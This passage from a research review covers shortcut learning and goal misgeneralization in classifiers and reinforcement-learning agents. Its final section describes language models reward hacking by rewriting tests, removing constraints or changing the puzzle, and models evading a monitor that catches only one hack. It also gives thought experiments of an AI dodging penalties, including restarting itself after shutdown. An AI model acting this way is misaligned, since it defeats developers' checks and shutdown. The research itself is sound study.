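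These effects are small, though. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the carton gap's rise from 30 to 36 points amounts to three pictures. The ImageNet-W gap, which covers all 50,000 pictures, moved by about half a point. Most of the increases Li and colleagues found on ImageNet are of this size. Apart from the carton gap and the results for EIIL, none of the twelve methods they compared worsened any measure by more than about 13% of its starting value. But on UrbanCars, methods that retrained the whole network with labels for one artifact made the gap for the other artifact two to four times as large.

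Part of the difference may come from retraining only the last layer, which was also the gentler option on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained end to end on repainted pictures. Compared with an ordinary network trained end to end, its texture loss was 4 points instead of 69, but its carton gap was 52 instead of 40 and its background loss was 7.8 instead of 5.5. However, its ordinary accuracy was only 60%, so something besides the shortcuts had changed.

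### Why the reliance moves

In UrbanCars, the picture counts explain much of why a network can rely on nearby objects after a repair for the background shortcut. Of the 4,000 training pictures of each type of car, 200 have a misleading background. The repair gives those 200 extra weight because a network that relies on the background gets them wrong. But 190 of them still show the usual object next to the car, so the network can get 95% of the emphasized pictures right by looking for cows and fire hydrants. Only the other ten have both a misleading background and a misleading object. Similarly, if designers add CoinRun levels with the coin in a new place, an agent could still learn to follow some other feature that goes with the coin in those levels.

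This explains why the network can use the object as a substitute, but it could also use the shape of the car, which always predicts the label correctly. A network's preference for the object probably has to do with *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the strength of this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. They trained networks on data with several features of different simplicity, each sufficient to predict the label.

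One of their datasets stacks two small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. Zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could use either half. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the test pictures reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles changed neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence. The vehicles are not hard to tell apart, since GoogLeNet got 95.4% right when trained on them alone.

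In a synthetic version, the data contained one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones, and the networks used only the simple one. When the researchers removed it from the training data, the same kind of network learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks had been able to learn them too. In another test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels while the complex ones predicted all of them, and the networks reached only 95% accuracy. Training several networks and combining their answers did not help, because each one had learned the same simple feature.

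This suggests that after the simplest cue is removed, the network will rely on the next simplest, which may not be the intended one. The inference is tentative because Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real artifacts are simpler than real objects. Their data were also artificial, partly because researchers had no general definition of a "feature". *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) supplies a definition and proves that the bias exists, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

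*Gradient starvation* is a proposed mechanism for the same behaviour. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on one picture is log(1 + e^−m), where m measures how strongly the network favours the correct label, and the correction sent back through the network has strength 1/(1 + e^m). When the network is undecided, m is 0 and the correction is 0.5. Once the background alone brings m to 5, the correction is 0.007, about 75 times weaker, so the network learns little about cars from that picture even though it shows one.

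The formal version concerns two features with strengths s₁ and s₂, where feature 1 is the stronger. If z₂ is how much the finished network responds to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

*Gradient Starvation* proves that, in a two-class task with two features whose learning is linked, making the first feature stronger makes the network respond less to the second. The proof applies to a network so wide that a linear approximation describes its training.

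Gradient starvation would explain why networks trained on UrbanCars switched from the background to the co-occurring object partway through ordinary training. After the first pass through the data, images whose background matched the label would produce only small corrections, while those with misleading backgrounds would still produce large ones. The object indicates the correct class in 19 out of 20 of the misleading images. Li and colleagues did not make this argument, and left a theory of the Whac-A-Mole effect to future work.

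If starvation is the cause, keeping a network from becoming too confident should let it learn more features. *Gradient Starvation* tests this with *spectral decoupling*, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖ŷ‖² to the loss, where ŷ is the network's raw outputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiment used coloured handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in testing. An ordinary network classified 23.7% of the test digits correctly. With the penalty, it classified 68.4% correctly, close to the 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits.

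The penalty had not removed the colour shortcut. Both networks scored 9.4% when the researchers showed them the colours without the digits, so both were still following colour. The ordinary network was completely certain of its wrong answers, while the penalized one was unsure, and the digit's shape, when visible, could outweigh the colour. *Gradient Starvation* compares this to a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows, where learning to follow the arrows does no harm as long as the learner also learns chess.

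The researchers acknowledge that they tuned the penalty on the test conditions, so the results are weaker than they look. Li and colleagues also tried spectral decoupling. On UrbanCars, it cut the accuracy drop caused by misleading objects from 11.2 to 3.6 points and the drop caused by misleading objects and backgrounds together from 69.2 to 36.1, but the drop caused by backgrounds alone hardly changed. It didn't help on ImageNet, where they retrained only the last layer.

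Two other findings fit the idea that cues compete. *MiMu* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on pictures with misleading backgrounds, and then added watermarks as a second shortcut. The networks then relied less on the background, even though nobody had repaired that shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of how easily a network learns a feature. It rises as a shortcut's correlation with the label strengthens, but it can miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one. An engineer who checks for shortcuts only once, before any repair, may therefore find only the first.

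### Repairing several shortcuts together

Since patches interfere with one another, Li and colleagues propose applying them all at once in separate parts of the network. Their method, *Last Layer Ensemble*, uses several last layers that share one set of internal features. One last layer trains on the original pictures, and each of the others trains on a single kind of altered picture, such as those with repainted textures or added watermarks. A small classifier learns to recognize which kind of alteration a picture has, and its prediction for a new picture determines how much weight each last layer gets.

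On UrbanCars, the ensemble uses pictures with the background or the object swapped between the two types of car. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.7%, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points with misleading backgrounds, 2.7 with misleading objects and 5.9 with both. With standard training, the drops were 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. The ensemble's results required training the whole network. Training only the last layers, with the shared features frozen, gave a drop of 43.3 points when both the background and the object were misleading.

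On ImageNet, the ensemble reduced reliance on every shortcut measured, compared with the baseline with a retrained last layer. The carton gap fell from 30 to 10 points, the ImageNet-W gap from 25.4 to 6.2, the background loss from 5.2 to 3.8, and the texture loss from 69 to 61, which is still very large. The gains also varied with the network. On the largest one tested, the carton gap fell only from 30 to 28, a difference of one picture.

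Using a separate last layer for each repair seems to matter. A single last layer trained on all the altered pictures had a carton gap of 18 and a texture loss of 67. Keeping the layers separate but averaging their outputs equally, without the classifier that weights them, gave a carton gap of 36, which was worse than with no repair.

The method works only on known shortcuts, because someone has to write a program that alters each one. For UrbanCars, that program used the exact outlines of the car and the object. Li and colleagues concede that the ensemble may strengthen unidentified types of shortcut. If they had not noticed the watermark, they would have trained the ensemble on repainted textures and swapped backgrounds, each of which alone raised the carton gap to 36. They recommend finding and interpreting shortcuts before repairing them, because theory rules out a repair that makes no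 assumptions about which features to trust.

### Later tests

Reruns suggest that the effect is real but that its size depends on the details of training. In the UrbanCars experiments in *Peel, Don't Whack*, which also used a ResNet-50, standard training lost 8.3 points to misleading backgrounds, 10.1 to misleading objects and 61.4 to both. The background loss was about half what Li and colleagues had measured. EIIL, which had earlier shifted so much of its reliance from one shortcut to the other, hardly differed from standard training. A newer method called Sebra did show this shift, cutting the background loss to 3.8 points while the object loss rose to 14.8, though the object loss varied by about 8 points between runs.

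Two methods in that comparison cut all three losses to below 4 points. The first was given a list of the shortcuts written by people. It lost 0.5 points when backgrounds misled, 2.1 when objects did, and none when both did, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.3%. When the researchers swapped only a picture's background, its answers changed in 1.0% of cases, compared with 22.9% for standard training. The second, ShortcutProbe, had no labels for either shortcut. Its losses were all around 3 points, and its ordinary accuracy was 94.3%. This suggests that people may not always need to name the shortcuts, but success on one set of pictures with two pasted-in artifacts doesn't show that the method would find a watermark nobody had noticed.

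Larger models trained on far more data still have this problem. Li and colleagues found a carton gap of 12 to 16 points in CLIP, a family of models trained on huge numbers of captioned web pictures, without any training on ImageNet. They point out that cartons in a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP also carry watermarks. Another large model, SWAG, lost 20 points on drawings and other artistic renditions, compared with 50 for an ordinary network of the same design, but its background loss was about twice as large, at 10.4 points instead of 5.4.

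More recent work on CLIP is mixed. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP is more robust to misleading correlations than simple linear classifiers are, and that larger versions do better. But CLIP did worse than those classifiers on pictures containing text, and watermarks are a form of text. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 versions of CLIP, identifies common backgrounds, such as grassland behind zebras, as a main source of the errors that remain.

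In language models, size seems to have the opposite effect. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys studies of models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. If every example that mentions a city happens to express a negative opinion, the model may label the next sentence about a city as negative too. Several of the studies found larger models more prone to such shortcuts. One explanation the survey cites is that larger models learn more from the examples, including any shortcuts in them.

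The closest parallel to the Whac-A-Mole effect in language models involves *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These models tend to give longer answers higher scores, and engineers can correct for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length alone can redirect training towards answers that flatter the user or sound more confident. The paper assumes that the reward model relies on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. Flattery is a likely candidate, because human annotators systematically reward it.

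## Correcting a proxy goal by changing the training situations

Pasting watermarks onto pictures of every class corresponds, for an agent, to adding training levels where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. Langosco and colleagues tried this in CoinRun by training a series of agents and varying how often the coin appeared in a random place. They measured how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin moved in just 2% of levels did this far less often, and moving it more often helped further.

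The CoinRun result looks better than the classifier results. In Delzer and Bender's harsher Squares test, 2% of the training pictures were also exceptions, but the uncorrected network got nearly all such pictures wrong. The difference may be partly due to the number of exceptions, since 2% of their 800 pictures is 16, while 2% of 100,000 CoinRun levels is 2,000.

The agent also has to lose enough reward by following the proxy in the added levels. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but agents still used location as a proxy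 unless the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner loses little reward if the cheese is only a few squares away.

### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these two factors, how rare distinguishing levels are and how much return is lost by pursuing the proxy in them, into a theorem. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use. C is again the margin by which pursuing the proxy can fall short in a distinguishing level, and returns (total rewards) run from 0 to 1. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so the theorem also needs a tolerance ε, the amount by which a policy may fall short of the best average return and still count as trained.

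Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which all three of these hold:

- its average return in training is within ε of the best possible
- it is an ideal policy for the proxy goal in use
- its average return in use is more than βC below the best possible

Suppose α = 0.005, ε = 0.01, C = 0.8 and β = 1, so that one training level in 200 distinguishes the two goals and every level in use does. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere does as well as possible in 99.5% of the training levels, because the two goals require the same behaviour there. In the other 0.5% it can lose at most 1 point per level, so its average loss is at most 0.005 × 1 = 0.005. This is within the tolerance of 0.01, so the agent counts as trained. In use, it falls more than 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 short of a perfect agent, so if a perfect agent would score 1, this one scores less than 0.2.

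Adding distinguishing levels can rule out an agent that pursues the proxy in all of them. If the agent loses more than 0.8 in each, its average training loss is more than 0.8α, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.01 once α reaches 0.0125. But an agent that pursues the proxy in only some of these levels could still count as trained. With α = 0.02, an agent that does so in half of them and loses 0.85 each time has an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.0085, which is within the tolerance.

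The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, which the theorem does not cover.

### What ordinary training needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents on mixes containing from 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The ordinary training method, *domain randomization*, draws levels at random from each fixed mix.

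| Game | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Going to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Going to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. At shares below those in the table, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On the distinguishing levels they did well at the proxy goal, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal.

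The 2% share that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game. It would have been too little in two of these three games, and Langosco and colleagues had not tried smaller shares in CoinRun.

The required share also depends on how easily the agent can pick up the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese one, to tilt learning towards the dish. With one grid for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust at very small shares, but extra grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce the wrong goal. This resembles the simplicity bias in image classifiers.

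Longer training can partly substitute for more exceptions. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce the tolerance ε. Longer training had diminishing returns at lower shares, where even 1,500 million steps did not achieve what the methods described next usually achieved in 200 million.

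### Choosing levels by regret

If designers know that the agent is heading for the corner, they can simply add more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. This is a patch, and it requires someone to have noticed the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training objective that doesn't. It uses *regret*, the gap between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that the agent gets:

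G_R(π, θ) = max_π′ V_R(π′, θ) − V_R(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ the level and R the intended goal. A program called the *adversary* looks for the mix of levels on which the agent's expected regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce its regret on them. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary supplies more mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent changes. The adversary doesn't need a description of the proxy, because it uses only the difference between the agent's score and the best score it could have gotten.

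The objective, *minimax expected regret*, is to find the policy with the lowest regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for it. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum gets a return within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels in deployment.

The proof is short. A policy that can see the whole level can behave ideally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on the worst mix, and therefore on every mix, including the one it meets in use. In the earlier example, the agent that pursued the proxy everywhere had a regret of more than 0.8 in use, so it can't be within 0.01 of the minimum. The share α doesn't appear in the theorem, so it doesn't matter how rare the distinguishing levels are in the original training mix, provided the adversary can find them.

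Conversely, a policy whose return is within ε of the best achievable under every mix of levels has worst-case regret within ε of the lowest achievable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an adversary that looked for levels where the agent scored badly, instead of levels with high regret. This failed because an agent also scores badly in a maze where a wall cuts off the cheese, and it can't learn anything from training there. In Cheese in the Corner, these impossible mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixes, but only about 18% of the randomly generated corner mazes. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Using regret avoids this problem because no agent could do better in an impossible maze, so regret there is zero.

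Theorem 2 has a limitation that matters for realistic agents, which rarely see everything relevant to their situation. Suppose two levels look identical, but the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy can do well in both, so the best it can guarantee is a regret of about 0.5. Once the agent's regret in other levels is below 0.5, this objective gives it no reason to improve in them, and a proxy goal that adds less than 0.5 regret there could survive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive a looser guarantee for such cases and point to a refinement of the objective that could address the problem.

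### How well the adversaries did

No practical method finds the true worst case, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing approximations. *Prioritized level replay* (PLR) generates levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096 levels. The agent trains only on levels from the buffer. *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting position, and keeps the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

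Both methods need the best possible return in each level, which is normally unknown. The researchers tried a practical estimate, which is the highest return the agent has ever had in that level. They also tried what they call an oracle, which computes the exact value with an algorithm written for the particular game.

The adversaries mostly did what the theory predicts. They chose distinguishing levels more often than the original mix supplied them, and agents learned the intended goal at shares of these levels where ordinary training failed. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked with 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with the oracle did well in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because estimating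 regret requires playing extra levels.

For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested an agent from each training setup on one maze, placing the cheese in each of its 122 available squares in turn. Agents trained with better methods got the cheese in more positions, but even in the successful cases, some agents still failed at some squares.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 3, but the agent has never got more than 1.2 and now averages 1. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the adversary passes over the level. The estimate is most misleading in levels where the agent has never come close to doing the right thing, which include the levels that would correct the agent.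 ACCEL's level editing made this worse because it let the adversary move further in the wrong direction than PLR could.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, identify the same flaw in work on making agents more competent. In their example, a maze has a door and a key. The agent can ignore both in most random mazes and walk to the goal, but in a few the door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch the key first. These are the hardest levels, and an estimate based on the best return so far scores them low because the agent hasn't solved them. Mead and colleagues also found that methods like PLR, which select from randomly generated levels, fail in larger environments, where useful levels become too rare to turn up.

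The replacement estimate of regret takes the critic's highest prediction of future reward along a stretch of the agent's path and subtracts what the stretch turned out to be worth. If the critic at one point predicted a reward of 10 and the agent ended up with 2, the estimated regret is about 8. This could also help with proxy goals. The critic in CoinRun predicted a reward at the end wall, so a level with the coin elsewhere would produce a large regret estimate when no reward came.

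But a critic can also predict rewards that are impossible to get, which would fill training with unsolvable levels. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. For an agent with a proxy goal, that rule could exclude the levels it most needs to train on.

### Whether the right levels exist and score correctly

Theorem 2 covers only levels the adversary can choose. If every available level is non-distinguishing, the proxy never produces regret, so no adversary can help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point more generally. It uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for training situations in which two goals lead to the same behaviour, and proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralization.

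Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the assumption is often reasonable because designers can train agents in a very wide range of simulated situations, including ones that another model generates. Where it fails, they suggest other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert when it is in an unfamiliar situation.

Their experiments show that the result depends heavily on what the designers allow to vary. When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, PLR had none to select. Agents trained with a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese to a random square learned the intended goal even then. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding edit switched levels between many keys with few chests and few keys with many chests. The designers had to make the cheese's position adjustable, but they didn't have to identify "go to the corner" as a proxy for the adversary. A CoinRun designer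 who regarded the coin as a fixed part of the finish line would not have let the adversary move it.

Even so, this requires less of people than repairing a classifier does. Li and colleagues needed a program for each known shortcut, while a list of everything that can move in a maze covers proxies that nobody has thought of. That list is short for a maze, but the designers of an agent that handles email or writes software would have to decide which features of its situations can vary, and they could leave out the one that matters.

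The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels, and a mistake there is more serious with an adversary, because the adversary measures regret against the reward as written. If that reward is wrong in some rare level, an agent that behaves as its designers intended will score below the maximum there. The adversary will then select the level repeatedly, and the agent will learn to exploit the mistake. In ordinary training, that level might appear too rarely to have much effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare situations and encourage safe behaviour despite the uncertainty, but they don't develop such a method.

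### Asking a language model to review the agent

Designers may sometimes be able to show an agent a new situation but not score it or add it to training. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, designed a repair for this case that uses a language model to supply the missing judgement. They used the maze from Langosco and colleagues in which cheese appears within a region around the upper right corner, and trained agents with region sizes from 1 to 10.

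The researchers paused training after two thirds of the planned steps and gave GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, written records of 300 of the agent's runs. They asked it how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and collected 158 runs. They formed 1,800 pairs from these runs and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was better. It tended to choose whichever run came second, so they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

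A reward model trained on these preferences replaced the game's own reward for the last third of training, which took place in the original mazes, with the cheese still near the corner. In mazes with the cheese anywhere, the resulting agents scored better than agents trained on the game's reward throughout for seven of the ten region sizes, and about the same for the other three. The improvement was greatest at size 4.

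There was no improvement at region size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. GPT-4 had identified the problem, and the reward model had learned from runs in which the cheese was elsewhere. But the agent never met such a maze during the rest of its training, so it never lost reward by going to the corner. Even with a correct diagnosis and a better reward, the training itself still needs to include situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. An equal mixture of the reward model's reward and the game's reward was also no better than the game's reward alone for region sizes below 4.

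The 80% figure overstates how well the method discovers unknown proxies. Nait El Barj and Sautory had already told GPT-4 that the agent might fail to reach the cheese in new settings. In the one answer they print in full, GPT-4 lists eight possible problems, including changing walls, irregular mazes and fake cheeses. The researchers followed up only the cheese's location, which they knew was the real problem. Langosco and colleagues had also published this maze failure in 2022, so it may have been in GPT-4's training data.

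GPT-4 was better at judging routes through mazes than at finding them. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of them needing three moves or fewer, but when it was shown 100 mazes with a route through each, it judged correctly in 77% of cases whether the route reached the cheese. Half of the routes did, so guessing would have given 50%. Newer models would probably be better at both solving and judging. If judging stays easier than solving, a reviewer could help to correct agents more capable than itself, provided the records it receives show the difference between the goal and the proxy.

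### When the agent already has a goal

A-ClArC repairs a classifier that has already been trained, whereas most of the experiments with agents don't start from a trained agent. Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. included levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one from the beginning of training, so their results are about preventing a proxy goal. An agent that has already learned one may respond differently.

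Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an old goal during later training. Their agents learned to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a different target. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on every pair from a set of 24 objects to see which object each agent went to first. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to compute the scores.

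After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first target, even features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned much less about the second target's new features. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

The researchers also built a simple model that reproduces these effects. In its basic form, each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training raises the weights of the target's features equally until the target's value reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2 and all weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 1 each. Training then moves to a red ring, which already has a value of 1 because it is red, so red and ring each gain only 0.5. The red ring now has a value of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, but the red cross has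 a value of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The agent has learned its new task but would still prefer the old target if both were present. The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of others. With a single set of 57 fitted numbers, it predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than the alternatives they tried.

The old goal persisted because the new target was the only object in the second-stage mazes for these 108 agents, so valuing the old target did not reduce their reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels non-distinguishing. Rewarding the right goal doesn't by itself remove the wrong one. The old target also has to be present, and going to it has to reduce the agent's reward.

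Brown and Young tested only one type of network, one training algorithm and one simple kind of maze, and trained each agent once. Their agents generalized more by shape than by colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent went by colour, so the direction of the bias can change between setups. A version of the model that ignored the order of the two training stages did almost as well as the full one, so the order mattered less than one might expect. A version that considered only the last stage did worse.

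## Penalizing the misbehaviour that a monitor detects

Training in more situations doesn't help when the reward function rewards behaviour the designers don't want. Developers can instead run a monitor during training and subtract reward whenever it flags misbehaviour. The penalty covers only what the monitor detects, and the agent may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

### The closest plan still allowed

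Eliezer Yudkowsky described this difficulty in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the website Arbital. Suppose an AI ranks plan X highest, and its designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything objectionable about X. The AI's next choice may be X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. X′ will probably share whatever made X score highest, because the two plans differ only slightly.

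His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out people's garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the prohibited list, it considers inventing a new one. When the penalty covers any drug that the AI forces on people, it plans to build a separate machine to force drugs on them, then to pay humans to do it, and then to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each patch seems to work until the AI becomes capable of thinking of another plan.

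Yudkowsky expects this to happen under three conditions. First, the AI is searching for plans that meet some criterion, so the search continues after one plan is blocked. Second, there are too many similar plans for the designers to describe them all. In tic-tac-toe, they could forbid the centre square and check all nine squares to be sure that no other was a near-copy of it. Third, the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess has too many positions to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it doesn't need an endless list of forbidden moves. Training a network is also a kind of search, which may be why the Whac-A-Mole effect in classifiers looks so similar.

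Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a problem as *patch-resistant* if most simple fixes would only make it reappear somewhere else, though it may still be solvable. One source of patch resistance is that some behaviours help with almost any goal. An AI that is penalized for deleting its shutdown function could write a program that restarts it after a shutdown. If the designers penalize that too, it could build another system to continue its work while it is off. The other source is that what people want is complicated. If designers replace the goal "make people smile" with "produce the brain states that normally cause smiling", the AI may give people heroin instead of forcing them to smile.

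A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul largely agreed with the argument but doubted it would matter much. He thought reasonable developers wouldn't build a system that maximizes something while avoiding a list of bad cases, because that approach "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky suspected they mainly disagreed about whether advanced agents will end up maximizing something over a large space of options. Current training with a reward and a penalty has the form that Paul considered hopeless, at least on a small scale, so researchers can test what happens.

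### Learning the rule behind the patches

Patches would be much more useful if an agent could work out what they have in common. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, raises this possibility in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It breaks a blue one, then a red one, and gets a new rule each time. The robot would do better to infer that it shouldn't break vases at all.

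Armstrong's more ambitious version starts with unrelated rules, such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings. He would like the AI to infer from them that it shouldn't imprison small children. He asks whether enough examples would let an AI deduce most of the other restrictions people want, and whether it might learn to manipulate people instead. He later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

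One argument in the discussion below the post is that the network may generalize as people hope, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules first and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The discussion also includes the counterargument that the intended rule isn't always the simplest. If people deliver the reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may fit the training data more simply than any description of what they wanted. The same bias toward simple rules led the networks of Shah and colleagues to rely on digits and ignore vehicles.

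### Three ways to cheat at a number puzzle

An experiment on this needs a task where researchers can recognize every kind of cheating, even if the training monitor cannot. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) builds one from the game Countdown. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. With 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 19, a correct answer is 2 × 5 + 9.

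The model receives the puzzle as two short computer files, one for the solution and one containing the test that checks it, and it returns both. It earns the reward if its returned solution passes its returned test. The researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle, and they count an attempt as reward hacking if it passes the returned test but fails this check. There are several ways to cheat:

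- *Trivial test:* the model replaces the test with one that accepts anything.
- *Constraint removal:* it deletes the check that each number appears once, so that 5 + 5 + 9 passes.
- *Problem substitution:* it changes the puzzle, for example by setting the target to 16, and answers 2 + 5 + 9.

Khalifa and colleagues found that a model's earlier training strongly affects whether it starts cheating. When they trained eight models directly on the puzzles with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then trained other models to imitate 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, before applying the same reinforcement learning. Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in more than 80% of attempts at their peak. Another model of similar size, Llama 3.1-8B, still hardly cheated.

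All the penalties that Khalifa and colleagues tried reduced cheating to below 20% of attempts, and the models kept improving at the puzzles. Larger penalties worked better. An honest solution earned 1, a hack earned 1 − p, where p was the penalty, and an attempt that failed the test earned 0. With p = 0.75, a successful hack earned 0.25, so a model that could honestly solve more than a quarter of the puzzles would earn more by trying to solve them. With p = 0.25, it would have to solve more than three quarters.

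The penalties covered every kind of cheating, because all the hacks require altering a file, which a simple comparison with the original reveals. As in the tic-tac-toe case, designers can describe everything they want to forbid. Removing the cheating examples from the imitation data worked even better. It led to almost no cheating and the highest rate of honest solutions, but it required checking every example against the original puzzle.

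### A monitor that detects one of the three

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same puzzles with a weaker monitor, which detected every trivial test but no other hack. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, after the same kind of imitation training. Following the imitation training, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts, including 2.0 points from trivial tests, 1.6 from constraint removal and 0.8 from problem substitution.

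Without a penalty, the model learned to use trivial tests in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped using them entirely, but it removed the constraint check in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. If the model can honestly solve 60% of the puzzles, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, removing the constraint check earns 1 if it always passes, and a trivial test earns 1 minus the penalty. Raising the penalty makes the trivial test less attractive, but removing the check still earns more than an honest attempt.

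Developers who had only this monitor might conclude that the penalty had solved the problem. Ward and colleagues simulated such developers' choice among trained models by scoring each model on its reward minus twice its rate of detected hacks. Excluding models trained with Ward and colleagues' own method, the best-scoring model had been trained with a penalty, and it cheated in 28% of attempts.

This result supports Yudkowsky's broad prediction that a substitute will appear, but it is weaker evidence that the substitute will be the most similar one. Constraint removal resembles the trivial test more than problem substitution does, because it also weakens the test. But constraint removal was twice as common as problem substitution before training, so the model may have had more chances to be rewarded for it.

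The same thing happened in a much simpler task. Ward and colleagues trained a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, to answer questions about household objects. On questions about colour, the flawed reward paid 0.1 extra for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" (up to 0.3). The monitor detected every word except "indeed". The penalty for a flagged answer in this task was 10, which gives these totals:

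| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Flagged? | Reward after the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
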